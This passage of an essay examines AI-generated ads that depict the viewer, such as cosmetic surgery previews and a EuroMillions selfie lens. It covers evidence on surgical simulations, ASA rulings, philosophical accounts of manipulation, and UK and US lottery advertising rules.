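Seeing their own body made women more confident than seeing other women did. The difference of 0.9 points was statistically significant, but Godden and colleagues had decided beforehand that anything under 1.5 points was too small to matter clinically. Ordinary photographs of strangers could produce most of the difference between the first and third groups, although the difference between the first two groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

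The women were very sure afterwards of how they would look, even though they knew that they were seeing an average outcome and that their own might be better or worse. The 2021 paper does not report whether they were right. The software made a standard adjustment based on 135 earlier patients, after the researchers had excluded the best and worst results, and did not account for each woman's tumour or operation. An advertiser's preview, with a short disclaimer in place of a clinician's explanation, could easily produce the same confidence with less reason for it.

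The main source on outcomes after surgery is the review by El Sewify and colleagues, which covers 1,333 patients. Among people who had facial surgery (mostly nose operations), 79% of those who had seen a simulation were satisfied with the result, compared with 67% of those who had not. The breast surgery figures favour simulation even more strongly, but they are hard to believe as a measure of its effect. Complications affected 4% of the women who saw a simulation and 41% of those who did not, and seeing a simulation can't plausibly prevent 90% of complications. The women without simulations were also 19 years older on average (56 against 37), so the two groups probably had rather different operations.

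Previews seem to influence decisions. In the facial studies, 71% of patients said that a 3D simulation made them more confident about going ahead or made it easier to commit, in some cases compared with a flat picture. In one group of 75, 39 people heard suggestions during the imaging session for changes they had not considered, and 31 of them (41% of the group) adopted the changes. Some will have received good advice that the image helped the surgeon explain, and others may have bought more surgery than they needed, but the figures don't distinguish between them.

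These studies also cannot show whether previews lead more people to have surgery, because they followed only patients who had it. Someone who saw the simulated nose and decided surgery was not worth the money would not appear in the data, though helping people make that decision might be the most useful thing a preview can do.

There is better evidence that an accurate preview helps people choose between options. Godden and colleagues describe a study of 38 women who saw simulations before breast augmentation. Six months after surgery, 66% fully agreed that the simulation had represented the outcome, and another 24% partly agreed. 93% said it had helped them choose an implant size. Unlike a lottery player's picture of Fiji, the simulation gives the patient information about a real choice she has to make.

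*Three-Dimensional Simulation Accuracy and Patient Satisfaction With Rhinoplasty* (Yamamichi, Nakanishi and Chen, 2025) compared simulated and real noses in 38 patients and found that patients tended to be more satisfied when the simulation was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.66. With so few patients, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. The correlation might also reflect the surgeon's skill, since an operation that goes well will both please the patient and come out as planned.

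Surgeons have a reason to keep previews modest because they have to deliver the result. El Sewify and colleagues cite a study in which a panel rated 82.5% of real noses as better than their simulations, without knowing which picture was which. A company that supplies selfie previews to clinics does not perform the procedures, so it has less to lose from a flattering picture. None of these studies tested Ageless AI or SmileView.

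### Rulings on before-and-after pictures

British advertisers who use before-and-after photos must hold "signed and dated proof" that the photos are genuine and show an effect customers can expect, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary of the guidance. Another firm, Mishcon de Reya, says the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces the advertising codes, treats such photos like testimonials.

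In 2026 the ASA applied these principles to Maxxing, an app that scans users' faces with AI and gives them a plan for becoming more attractive. The advertisements, which ran in March and May, showed a teenage boy and a girl with low scores for skin and jawline, followed by better-looking people with high scores. The ASA reasoned that viewers would take the pictures as objective evidence of what the app could do, even though the "before" and "after" models appeared to be different people. The company supplied no evidence that the pictures were genuine or typical, so the ASA found them misleading. It also found the advertisements irresponsible because they were likely to exploit young people's insecurities about their looks.

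In an earlier case, from October 2024, the clinic Beautyjenics advertised a "liquid BBL", an injection of filler into the buttocks, on Facebook. The advertisement had before-and-after pictures, the words "real results" and appointments available for only a few days. The ASA assessed it before April 2025 and objected that results vary between patients, so the claims created unrealistic expectations and risked exploiting women's insecurities. It also objected to the deadline, because people need time to think about surgery.

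Neither case involved a picture of the viewer, and the rule about proof fits such pictures badly because no clinic can hold a signed and dated photo of a result that has not happened yet. A regulator could sensibly request records of how closely the clinic's earlier previews matched the outcomes, a match that Yamamichi and colleagues measured. The broader rules could still apply, since the code quoted in ASA's *Cosmetic interventions* counts a visual suggestion as a claim and bans exaggerating what a product can do.

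Labelling the picture as AI-generated would probably not be enough to correct a misleading ad. The law firm Wiggin concluded from an ASA ruling on a toy puppy advertised with AI footage that a disclosure cannot reverse a misleading overall impression.

On 17 December 2025, a coalition of 35 American attorneys general wrote to Meta about weight-loss advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including one that showed an AI-generated model losing 208 pounds in three weeks. They asked the company to prohibit AI-generated content in advertisements for weight-loss drugs, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Pushes Meta to Act* (2025). Such a ban would remove fabricated patients, but also any preview generated from a viewer's selfie, however accurate. The letter does not bind Meta.

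### How the products compare

| Product | Chance of the pictured outcome | Can the buyer check it? | Possible loss | Can the buyer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroMillions ticket | About 1 in 139.8 million for the jackpot | Yes, at the draw | £2.50 a ticket, but players can keep buying | Not after the draw |
| Cosmetic surgery | Fairly high: 74% of facial patients reported a match | Yes, after healing | The fee, and health if something goes wrong | Only in part, usually with more surgery |
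| Weight-loss drugs | Unknown for selfie previews | Yes, over months | Continuing fees and possible side effects | The buyer can stop, but has spent the money |
| CFD trading | Low: 80% of customers lose money, and few of the rest get rich | Their own results, yes; the promoter's wealth, hardly | Sometimes more than they invested | No, closing a bad trade makes the loss final |

The lottery picture is by far the least likely to come true, but a single losing ticket costs the buyer less than any other mistake in the table. A flattering surgery preview could do an individual buyer much more harm, even if it were accurate three times in four.

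Checking the outcome also protects buyers less in some of these markets than in others. If a clinic's previews regularly look better than its results, patients can compare them and complain, and future patients can read the complaints. A losing lottery ticket doesn't contradict the picture of Fiji, because the lottery never said that this ticket would win. Even thousands of losing players therefore give it no reason to make the next picture more modest. Trading falls between the two. Customers can see the losses in their accounts, but a seller can attribute them to the customer's lack of skill and offer another course.

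## Whether self-depicting images are manipulative

Suppose that Anna, an adult who occasionally plays the lottery, takes a selfie with a lens like the EuroMillions one. The lens produces a picture of her on a beach in Fiji, labelled as AI-made. Beside it she reads the odds of winning the jackpot, 1 in 139.8 million, and she buys a ticket for £2.50. The advertiser has not deceived her about the picture, the prize or the odds, and has not forced her to do anything. If it has wronged her at all, the most likely charge is manipulation.

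Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing, subverting or exploiting a person's decision-making, but philosophers disagree about the exact test for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) contrasts it with coercion and rational persuasion. Plenty of harmless behaviour is also neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Dressing up for a job interview, for example, gives the interviewer little evidence of what the candidate is like on other days. A good test has to either distinguish Anna's picture from a smart suit or show that the two are alike.

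### What the player can see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". Someone who can see an influence can weigh it like any other consideration, so the decision remains their own. They imagine a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who parade fine martinis in front of this person until the person drinks one have used temptation, not manipulation. Friends who quietly post articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person will see them have used manipulation, even though the person ends up doing what they themselves think best.

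Anna is in much the same position as the martini drinker. She knows who is behind the lens and what they want from her. On this account, she may have given in to temptation, perhaps foolishly, without being manipulated.

The viewer can't see everything about how such an image influences her. Susser and colleagues think a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets need not explain the psychology behind them, because an ordinary smoker can work out why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. They were answering an objection from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who asked whether such an explanation would be required. An influence is hidden when it defeats assumptions people can usually rely on. If smokers learned that the alcohol industry had paid officials to put the pictures there, they would rightly feel manipulated.

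Anna can work out that the beach is there to make winning attractive. She is less likely to guess that picturing a win might make it seem more probable. Experiments have found this effect for some events, but nobody has tested it with lottery ads that depict the viewer. If the picture had this effect on Anna, and the advertiser meant it to go unnoticed, she would have a better case that the ad manipulated her. Susser and colleagues list the availability heuristic among the weaknesses that manipulators can exploit.

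Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that people can also manipulate others openly. In one of his examples, Zaire, an online marketing expert who doesn't plan to have children, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her choice. Klenk thinks the marketers have still manipulated her. Susser and colleagues would reply that if Zaire could have resisted, she was moved by a bad reason rather than manipulated. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "manipulation", but it matters for Anna's case because the label and the printed odds clear the advertiser only if being open is enough to rule out manipulation.

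### What the advertiser is trying to do

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation by the influencer's aim. He treats belief, desire and emotion as three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those relevant to the choice in front of them. Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. An influencer acts manipulatively by trying to move a lever away from what the influencer believes is its ideal setting. Similarly, people lie when they assert what they believe to be false, even if it turns out to be true.

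Noggle does not object to vivid or emotional methods as such. Someone who describes starving children in detail to help a listener give their suffering the weight it deserves is trying to move the listener's psychological "levers" in the right direction.

Whether the lens is manipulative then depends on what the advertiser thinks of Anna's purchase. An advertiser who honestly believes that a ticket is a cheap pleasure, and wants her to see how pleasant it is, is not manipulating her. The same picture would be manipulative if the advertiser thought that a sensible person would keep the £2.50 and used the beach to stop her thinking about that. Noggle accepts this result. When another philosopher raised the case of a sincere advertiser, Noggle answered that sincerity makes the influence non-manipulative, though it may be wrong for other reasons, and hinted that such advertisers might not exist.

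Noggle writes that positive emotions, including hope, are appropriate for someone who wants a thing and believes it to be true or likely. Read strictly, this makes every hope of a jackpot a fault, which seems too harsh because people often hope for unlikely things without making any mistake. A better complaint is that the picture focuses Anna's attention on a one-in-139.8-million outcome, giving it far more prominence than its probability warrants, and that the advertiser presumably knows this.

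According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle restated his view in 2025 to say that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be a faulty belief, a faulty emotion or a failure of willpower. If paying £2.50 for a few days of daydreaming is not a mistake, the picture does not manipulate Anna. But Lockwood and colleagues attributed 43% of American lottery spending to bias, so other buyers may well be making a mistake, and a picture that helped cause it would be manipulative.

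### How much thinking a ticket needs

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Lottery tickets are one of his examples. He writes that manipulators often describe a choice in a way that makes one outcome vivid and appealing, when a more neutral description would leave people freer to weigh the choice.

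In Anna's case, the beach appeals to quick, automatic thinking and the odds to slower, deliberate thinking. But even true statements about odds can discourage deliberation. Sunstein discusses a health campaign that warns that a risk will triple, when it would rise only from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. A lottery could truthfully tell Anna that three tickets triple her chance of the jackpot, even though they would raise it only to about 1 in 46.6 million.

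Susser and colleagues object that the word "sufficiently" builds a value judgement into this definition. Suppose the police justifiably trick a kidnapper to save a hostage. Then they presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as they should have, so the trick would not count as manipulation. Sunstein had already offered an answer in his 2015 draft, where he said that "sufficiently" concerns only how much reflection takes place, and that whether the manipulation is justified is a separate matter.

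It is still unclear how much reflection is enough. Anna is spending only £2.50, so she can't need very much, and she has at least read the odds. Someone about to buy a tenth ticket for the same draw should probably stop and add up what they have spent. So the same picture could be barely manipulative for one customer and fairly manipulative for another.

Sunstein also thinks the influencer's role matters. He is fairly relaxed about milder manipulation in advertisements because everyone knows they exist to sell things. His ethical objection is stronger when the influencer is self-interested and when the influence bypasses people's deliberation. He holds governments to stricter norms in dealing with citizens, and the New York and Washington lotteries belong to their states. Allwyn, a private company, could therefore defend Anna's picture as ordinary advertising more easily than Washington's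 Lottery could.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own definition has two parts. An influencer $M$ aims to manipulate a person $S$ if and only if

1. $M$ aims for $S$ to do, think or feel something, $b$, through some method $m$, and
2. $M$ disregards whether $m$ reveals to $S$ any reasons there may be for $b$.

Anna's picture may well reveal a reason to buy a ticket, because it shows what a jackpot could pay for. But whether the picture is manipulative depends on whether the advertiser cared about revealing that reason when choosing it. An advertiser who would have used any picture that sold as many tickets meets both conditions, even if they also print the odds because a rule requires it.

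Suppose a lottery tests the beach image against a plain chart of players' average returns, intending to use whichever sells more tickets, and the chart wins. Klenk's definition has the strange consequence that the lottery still acts manipulatively, because it chose the more informative advertisement without caring that it was informative.

Klenk accepts such results because he uses "manipulation" neutrally. By his definition, parents also manipulate a young child when they get the child to do something without appealing to reasons, and he suspects that this is often permissible. It is therefore easy to show that the lens is manipulative in his sense, but this is a weak criticism without a theory of when careless influence is wrong.

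### Changing the case

The test case is a gentle one. The table shows how the four accounts apply when one feature of it changes at a time.

| Version of the case | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Sunstein | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna asks for the picture and sees the odds | Probably not manipulative | Only if the advertiser means to lead her astray | Mildly | Yes, if only sales matter to the advertiser |
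| She did not ask for it | Yes, if she can't tell how it influences her | No change | Somewhat more | No change |
| The advertiser hides the odds | Only if this also disguises the influence | Yes, if the advertiser thinks the odds matter to her choice | Clearly more | No change |
| The advertiser targets her as a heavy gambler | Yes, if she is unaware of it and it works | Yes, if the advertiser thinks she wants to stop | Much more | No change |
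| The advertiser wants a win to seem likelier than it is | Yes, if this works without her noticing | Yes, even if it fails | More | No change |

Snap has reserved the right to show people unrequested advertisements with their exact likeness. Such an advertisement might startle Anna, but she would at least notice it. A face that blends hers with a stranger's is a clearer case of hidden influence, because she might like it without noticing the resemblance. The legal scholar Ryan Calo pointed out in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) that companies can now reach people at any time instead of waiting for them to enter the marketplace. Anna chose to open the lens, but an unrequested picture might reach her when she is bored, lonely or short of money.

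Someone could object to the unrequested picture without calling it manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. If people have a right to control the use of their faces, the advertiser may have wronged Anna even if the picture had no effect on her.

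Hiding the odds matters most to Sunstein and Noggle. Noggle counts the deliberate omission of relevant information as manipulative, such as a charity not mentioning how much of each donation goes to salaries. Posner's reply to Sunstein, *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation*, treats manipulation as an indirect form of fraud, in which the manipulator sees that someone is entering a transaction with wrong assumptions and does not correct them. A lottery that knew its players overestimated their chances, and left out the odds for that reason, would fit this description. Susser and colleagues give the omission less weight by itself, because Anna could still see that somebody was trying to sell her a ticket.

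Printing the odds may also achieve less than it seems to. If players care mainly about having any chance at all, as American sales data suggest, the odds may not have affected Anna's decision even if she read them.

Targeting a heavy gambler makes the case much worse on three of the four accounts. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as covert influence that works by targeting and exploiting people's weaknesses. If the operator promotes the lens to Anna because she spends too much, she can see the picture but not why she received it. *Digital Market Manipulation* had already warned that companies can "uncover and even trigger consumer frailty at an individual level".

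On the hidden-influence account, Susser and colleagues hold that a temptation nobody could resist is coercion, and that one a person could resist is just a bad reason. If the operator told Anna openly why it had chosen her, they would have to say that it either coerced her or merely gave her a bad reason to play. Neither seems right for someone with gambling disorder who can resist on most days but not on a bad one.

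Noggle's account better explains how an open appeal can be manipulative. In one of his examples, Satan openly tempts the fasting Christ. This is manipulative because Satan is trying to make a desire overpower what Christ thinks he has most reason to do. An operator who knows that a customer is trying to stop gambling and still sends a picture of Fiji is doing much the same thing.

The last change concerns the advertiser's aim. The Effie entry for New York's campaign gave its aim as making winning seem possible, which could mean two things that Noggle's account treats differently. Correcting a false belief that nobody wins would move belief towards its ideal, but trying to make players overestimate their own chances would be manipulative whether or not it worked.

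The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that no single condition defines manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an influence is more or less manipulative depending on features such as whether it exploits weaknesses, lacks transparency, has unwanted effects or departs from what people expect in the situation. This view fits the variations rather well, since each change gives Anna's picture another of these features and strengthens the case against it without crossing a sharp line.

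### Consent and fantasy as defences

An advertiser could defend the original case by pointing out that Anna asked for the picture. The picture doesn't deceive her, because she knows she wasn't in Fiji and knows the odds. Most of what she buys for £2.50 is a few days of hope, and the picture improves it. The advertiser could add that lotteries have always invited people to daydream, and that taking the picture away would overrule an adult's choice about a small pleasure.

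Consent is the strongest part of this defence. Sunstein argues that individual consent can justify manipulation, although transparency alone cannot. But his examples are people who want help controlling themselves, such as an alcoholic who tells his wife to use any technique to stop him drinking. Anna asked for an amusing picture from a company that wants her money. Her agreement to see herself on a beach does not by itself show that she agreed to any change in how likely a win feels to her.

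The advertiser can reply that people often agree to be moved without knowing how it is done. Cinema audiences accept film music without having its effects explained, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on the emotions in drama is not wrong at all. This is a good reply, but a cinema audience has already paid when the music starts, whereas Anna sees the picture before deciding whether to pay. A lottery could test how much her consent covers. If the pictures were found to raise ticket sales or players' estimates of their chances of winning, the lottery could tell players this before they took the selfie and count how many continued. If nearly all did, the advertiser's defence would be strong.

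It matters less that nothing in the picture is false, because true information can also mislead. Susser and colleagues note that a manipulator can remind people of an unimportant fact so that they give it too much weight. Here the problem would be the choice of which outcome to show. A slideshow with one picture for every possible EuroMillions ticket, each shown for one second, would last about four years and five months. Ignoring the smaller prizes, the jackpot winner's holiday would appear for one second, and the lens shows only that second. The advertiser can fairly answer that no advertisement shows a representative sample of outcomes, and that the odds beside the picture summarise the other outcomes.

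Anna's beliefs about her chance of winning matter even if the product is fantasy. If she is paying for the pleasure of anticipation, the picture is close to a free sample. It also reveals a genuine reason to buy, which should satisfy Klenk as long as the advertiser cares about revealing it. But Anna already has the picture before she buys anything. If looking at it were the whole pleasure, she could keep her £2.50, so the ticket must add to that pleasure by giving her a chance of winning.

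The best reply is that the size of the chance hardly matters to a daydream. Anna needs some chance of winning so that the fantasy isn't idle, but one in 139.8 million is enough. The reply is plausible for a first ticket but much less plausible for a tenth.

Calling an advertisement manipulative can also be condescending. In 2015 Sarah Skwire criticised the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller for calling various sales practices manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Skwire suggested that they did so because the buyers' choices looked irrational to *them*. The encyclopedia adds that talk of manipulation can itself undermine people's choices, especially those of people outside the elite. Critics of lottery advertising should therefore show that the picture changed a decision for the worse, not just that they themselves would have decided differently.

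The remaining argument appeals to tradition. Sunstein says it would be odd, and perhaps pointless, to condemn practices that people live with daily and hardly mind, although he makes an exception for entrenched wrongs such as discrimination. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether advertising is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp, who held in the 1980s that advertising can manipulate when it does more than inform, and Robert Arrington, who held that it seldom does. In 1997 Michael Phillips drew on a large body of evidence to argue that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power. A lottery could cite Phillips to argue that its pictures do little harm, but that argument would be hard to reconcile with an award entry in which its advertising agency claimed that the pictures raised sales.

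Generative AI might also make the tradition a poor guide. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to humans. But Tarsney is concerned with language models, and Klenk (2025), in *Ethics of Generative AI*, also begins with a conversation, in which a woman confides in a patient old friend whose spell of forgetfulness "has since been fixed". A silent picture may not deserve the same suspicion, since nobody would complain if a seaside caricaturist drew Anna as a millionaire.

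Unlike the caricaturist, an operator with a generative model and its customers' purchase records could depict a million people in a day, compare which images led to the most ticket sales, and adjust the next million accordingly. Sunstein warned more generally in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026) that AI and algorithms make it possible to manipulate people into giving up their time and money. The EuroMillions lens, with its fixed menu of scenes, seems closer to the caricaturist.

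### Whether the attempt is enough

Nobody has shown that pictures like Anna's change what gamblers believe or buy. On some accounts of manipulation, the pictures cannot yet be called manipulative without that evidence, while on others the evidence is irrelevant.

Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept". Someone who tells a lie that isn't believed has not deceived anyone. Similarly, the advertiser has manipulated Anna only if the hidden influence affected her decision. This is almost impossible to establish for one buyer, who might have bought the ticket anyway. An experiment could establish it only for players on average.

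Klenk objects that this makes manipulation depend on the victim. On this view, a car salesman who flatters a buyer's pride has not manipulated anyone if the buyer sees through it. A more alert victim could then have prevented the wrong, which comes close to blaming the victim. The view also encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining sellers.

Susser and colleagues offer a partial answer with their idea of manipulative *practices*, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A critic can condemn such a practice without showing how it affected any particular person. But the expectation still needs evidence, and for lottery selfies that evidence comes from research on elections, soft drinks and imagined encounters. It seems strong enough to condemn the secret targeting of heavy gamblers, but not Anna's lens.

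Sunstein holds that an attempt to influence people can be manipulative even if it fails, but his moral objection is stronger the more it succeeds. His welfare objection applies only if people also end up worse off. He notes that the same advertising campaign may manipulate some of its audience and prompt others to think, so an average effect of zero would not prove that it manipulated no one.

On Noggle's account, an attempt to manipulate is enough even if it fails, so the charge depends on what the advertiser intended. He doubts that blame and punishment suit manipulation, because outsiders can seldom know what a stranger intended. A company's intentions are easier to establish, since companies record their aims in briefs, emails and award entries. A campaign brief that described making players overestimate their chances would be better evidence for Noggle's charge than any sales figure.

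Software could remove even that evidence, because a system built only to sell more tickets may single out vulnerable customers without anyone intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible responses, including denying that this is manipulation and attributing it to careless designers. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, which sets out a version of Klenk's view, looks at a design's function, whatever anyone intended. On that view, the operator could not excuse the targeting by saying that nobody intended it.

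## What gambling advertising rules require

Regulators usually judge the advertisement itself and the audience it was likely to reach. This is easier than applying philosophers' tests for manipulation, which depend on what the advertiser intended or what happened in the buyer's mind. A picture of a lottery player in Fiji can therefore be manipulative by some of these tests and still be legal, or break a rule without influencing anybody.

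### The British codes

The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), an industry body, writes the British code for online, print and direct advertising. A separate code covers television and radio, and the ASA enforces both. Section 17 of the CAP code covers lotteries, including the National Lottery.

| Subject | What a lottery advertiser must not do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Money problems | Suggest that playing can solve financial concerns, replace a job or bring financial security | 17.3 |
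| Self-image | Suggest that playing can improve self-image or earn admiration | 17.6 |
| Attractiveness | Link playing to seduction, sexual success or enhanced attractiveness | 17.7 |
| Aspirations and credulity | Exploit those of children, young persons or other vulnerable persons | 17.12 |
| Under-18s | Appeal strongly to them, or direct National Lottery advertising at them | 17.13, 17.14 |
| Under-25s | Show anyone who is, or seems, under 25 gambling or (with narrow exceptions) in a significant role | 17.15, 17.16 |
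| Luck | Exploit cultural beliefs or traditions about luck | 17.17 |

The rule on aspirations and credulity protects only children, young people and other vulnerable people. Although it seems well suited to pictures of a dream life, it doesn't protect Anna, the occasional player with the Fiji picture, because she is in none of these groups. Someone with gambling disorder would presumably count as vulnerable, but the ASA would still have to find that the lottery had exploited that person's aspirations, which is hard to show when every adult gets the same ten holidays.

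The ASA publishes its rulings and tells advertisers to withdraw or change their advertisements, but it can't fine anyone. Gambling operators have an extra reason to comply because their licences require them to follow the codes, as CAP explains in its rules for betting and gaming. The Gambling Commission, which issues the licences, can act against a business that breaches the codes seriously or repeatedly.

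The National Lottery etc. Act 1993 governs advertising for the National Lottery, while the Gambling Act 2005 governs the promotion of other lotteries, according to CAP's *Betting and gaming lotteries*. *NOG 18. Lotteries*, an older guide for radio advertisers, also mentions a separate National Lottery code for advertising and sales promotion. The Gambling Commission regulates both the National Lottery and commercial gambling, as its acting chief executive, Sarah Gardner, told a UK parliamentary committee.

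Lotteries have long had more freedom to advertise than casinos or bookmakers. Until the 2005 Act, the only gambling advertisements allowed on television and radio were for football pools, bingo and permitted lotteries, including the National Lottery, according to UK Parliament's *Comprehensive ban on gambling advertising recommended by new Lords report* (2026).

### Money worries and the good life

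Lottery ads may show what winners do with their money, but they must not suggest that buying a ticket is a way out of financial trouble.

In a National Lottery advertisement that the ASA considered in 2018, a working fisherman's family won and moved from an unremarkable house to a nicer one. The advertisement never stated the amount won or suggested that the man would give up his job, as the clearance body Clearcast argued to the ASA. According to CMS Law-Now's *ASA ruling on Camelot UK Lotteries Ltd* (2018), the ASA saw a couple balancing work and children, and did not think the win had solved any financial concern.

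In 2023 the ASA upheld a complaint against a People's Postcode Lottery advertisement featuring Angie and Craig, a couple who had won £62,500 and could start planning their wedding again. The advertiser argued that a wedding is discretionary spending. The Daily Mail, which had carried the advertisement, said that Craig was shown going back to work and that the only other spending was on coffees for his colleagues. According to Lewis Silkin's *When is describing a cash prize irresponsible* (2023), the ASA expected people to connect the win directly with the couple's ability to resume their plans.

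The different outcomes seem to depend on how the winners were living before they won. The fisherman's family were managing, whereas Angie and Craig had put their wedding on hold. The size of the purchase can't explain the difference, because a bigger house costs far more than a wedding.

A Health Lottery advertisement with the headline "Mortgage? What mortgage?" also broke the rule. The company told the ASA that suggesting ways to spend a prize was a standard technique and that a top prize of £100,000 was too small to imply financial security. The ASA disagreed because many people would see paying off their largest debt as a solution to their financial concerns.

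A selfie lens shows the player in Fiji but leaves out their life before the win, such as an overdraft or a rented flat. Under these rulings, that should help the advertiser, since a holiday is one of the "other benefits" of winning that lotteries may mention. But players know their own circumstances, and one who is in debt may well look at the picture and see winning as a way out, even though the ASA would find nothing in the picture to object to.

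### Exaggerated chances and luck

Section 17 has no rule specifically about exaggerating the chance of winning, so complaints have to rely on more general rules. In one Health Lottery advertisement, a previous winner told viewers, "You've a very good chance of winning". Clearcast had approved the line as the man's personal opinion, but the ASA upheld the complaint.

Prize promotions, such as draws on food packets, do have an explicit rule that promoters must not mislead people by exaggerating their chances of winning. CAP explained the rule in advice that was under review in April 2025, citing a 2018 ASA ruling against the food company McCain. McCain had advertised "£3 million of prizes available" but awarded only 0.56% of them, worth about £16,800 if all the prizes had the same value. The ASA said McCain should have given a realistic indication of the chances of winning.

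A lottery draw is not this kind of promotion, and EuroMillions pays out its jackpots. Still, the McCain ruling is useful to a critic of Anna's picture, because the ASA accepted that the mechanic was not necessarily a problem but objected to the overall impression. To apply that reasoning to the lens, the ASA would have to decide that seeing oneself as a winner gives a false impression of the odds. Nobody has done the experiment that would support that finding, and the printed odds would count in the lottery's favour.

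Advertisers can be bolder when they describe their aims to each other. Allwyn's revival of the old Lotto slogan "It Could Be You" was meant to spread "win belief across the nation", according to Ads of the World's *It Could Be You*. The slogan is true of anyone with a ticket, but the campaign also brought back a celestial hand representing the magical moment of winning, which comes closer to breaking the rule about beliefs in luck. The ASA cleared an earlier advertisement in which a man found a £1 coin down the back of his armchair, felt lucky and bought a ticket. That case offers little guidance on the rule because the advertiser's defence was mostly about whether he should have spent the pound on food.

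### Young faces and invented people

According to Mondaq's *ASA and CAP annual report 2025*, the ASA applies the same rules to advertisements however they are made, and it dealt with a growing number of complaints about AI-generated advertisements in 2025. The ASA ruled against the betting brand Midnite in two cases on gambling advertisements with AI-generated people.

In May 2025 Midnite posted an AI-generated video on X, labelled as a parody, of the footballer Trent Alexander-Arnold giving a farewell speech to his Liverpool teammates. Midnite argued that the video was a joke about football, with no odds or links, and not an advertisement. The ASA treated it as an advertisement because it showed Midnite's logo throughout and included a safer-gambling message. The ASA also decided that an AI likeness that people would clearly recognise counts as a depiction of the real player, who appeals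 strongly to children.

Midnite could not rely on X's age limit either, because users had declared their own ages. The ASA cited a 2022 survey in which 32% of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media account had at least one account that listed their age as 18 or over. Age targeting on Snapchat could face the same objection if an advertisement appealed strongly to children. A scene of dinner in New York probably wouldn't appeal strongly to them, but a camera effect that changes the user's surroundings might, whatever scene it shows.

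The ASA does not treat every playful AI image as childish. According to Focus Gaming News' *UK ad watchdog clears Buzz Bingo use of action figure trend*, it cleared a computer-generated picture of an adult as an action figure, partly because the style was realistic rather than cartoonish. Only followers of a bingo hall's Facebook page who had declared they were adults could see the post.

The second Midnite case concerned a TikTok advertisement from July 2026 with an AI-generated man using the betting app. The ASA decided that his features, clothes and excited manner made him look to be in his late teens or early twenties (Evans, 2026, *ASA upholds complaint against Midnite over AI-generated character in TikTok ad*). The affiliate (a marketing partner) that made the advertisement argued that the man was not real and so had no age (Tupikova, 2026, *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around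 an AI Character*). The argument failed because the rule also covers anyone who *seems* to be under 25.

The under-25 rule is probably the biggest problem for the EuroMillions lens. Allwyn aimed the lens at over-18s, which meets the rule on who may see a National Lottery advertisement but not the rule on who may appear in one. A 20-year-old who takes a selfie becomes the central figure in the picture. Allwyn could argue that it did not choose to feature this person, though the software is designed to put players in the scene. A stronger argument is that a picture only the player sees can't make the lottery look youthful to anyone else. An image model could cause the same problem by smoothing a 27-year-old's skin so that they look under 25. Allwyn could avoid most of these problems by offering the lens only to people well over 25.

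### American lotteries advertise for themselves

American states run their own lotteries, so the advertiser is often part of the government that would otherwise regulate it. New York's gaming regulator, the State Gaming Commission, also runs the lottery. Public Gaming's *New York State Gaming Commission launches new advertising campaign* (2024) describes a television and radio campaign, "A Chance to Dream", which reminded players that their spending benefits public schools. In 2026 the commission's chair, Brian O'Dwyer, promoted the latest campaign by saying that the chance of a life-changing win "certainly lends itself to daydreaming", according to Lottery Daily.

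The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has little power over advertising by state lotteries. The FTC Act lets it pursue deceptive practices by "persons, partnerships, or corporations", and in 1990 a federal appeals court held, in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC*, that a state acting in its sovereign capacity is not a "person" under the Act. A state selling scratch cards is arguably acting more like a business than a sovereign, but in practice state lotteries have operated outside the federal truth-in-advertising standards that bind private companies. The agencies and software suppliers they hire are private companies, however, and the FTC can act against an agency that helps make an advertisement it knows, or should know, is deceptive.

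State law then matters more. Washington's lottery statute requires the lottery's commission to ensure that any advertising or promotion conspicuously displays an estimate of the probability of buying a winning ticket. This requirement is more specific than anything in section 17 of the British code. Lotto Life's description of how to use the state's selfie app doesn't mention odds, but that is weak evidence that the app didn't show them, since a blogger might easily ignore the small print.

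The Washington wording also has a weakness, because a "winning ticket" can be one that wins any prize. About 1 in 13 EuroMillions tickets wins something, so under a rule like Washington's an advertiser could print "1 in 13" beside a picture of a life that only the jackpot would pay for. The figure would be accurate for winning any prize, but more than ten million times the chance of winning the jackpot.

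Minnesota goes further by barring its lottery from presenting a game as a way to relieve anyone's financial difficulties, or from urging people to bet by misrepresenting their chance of winning.

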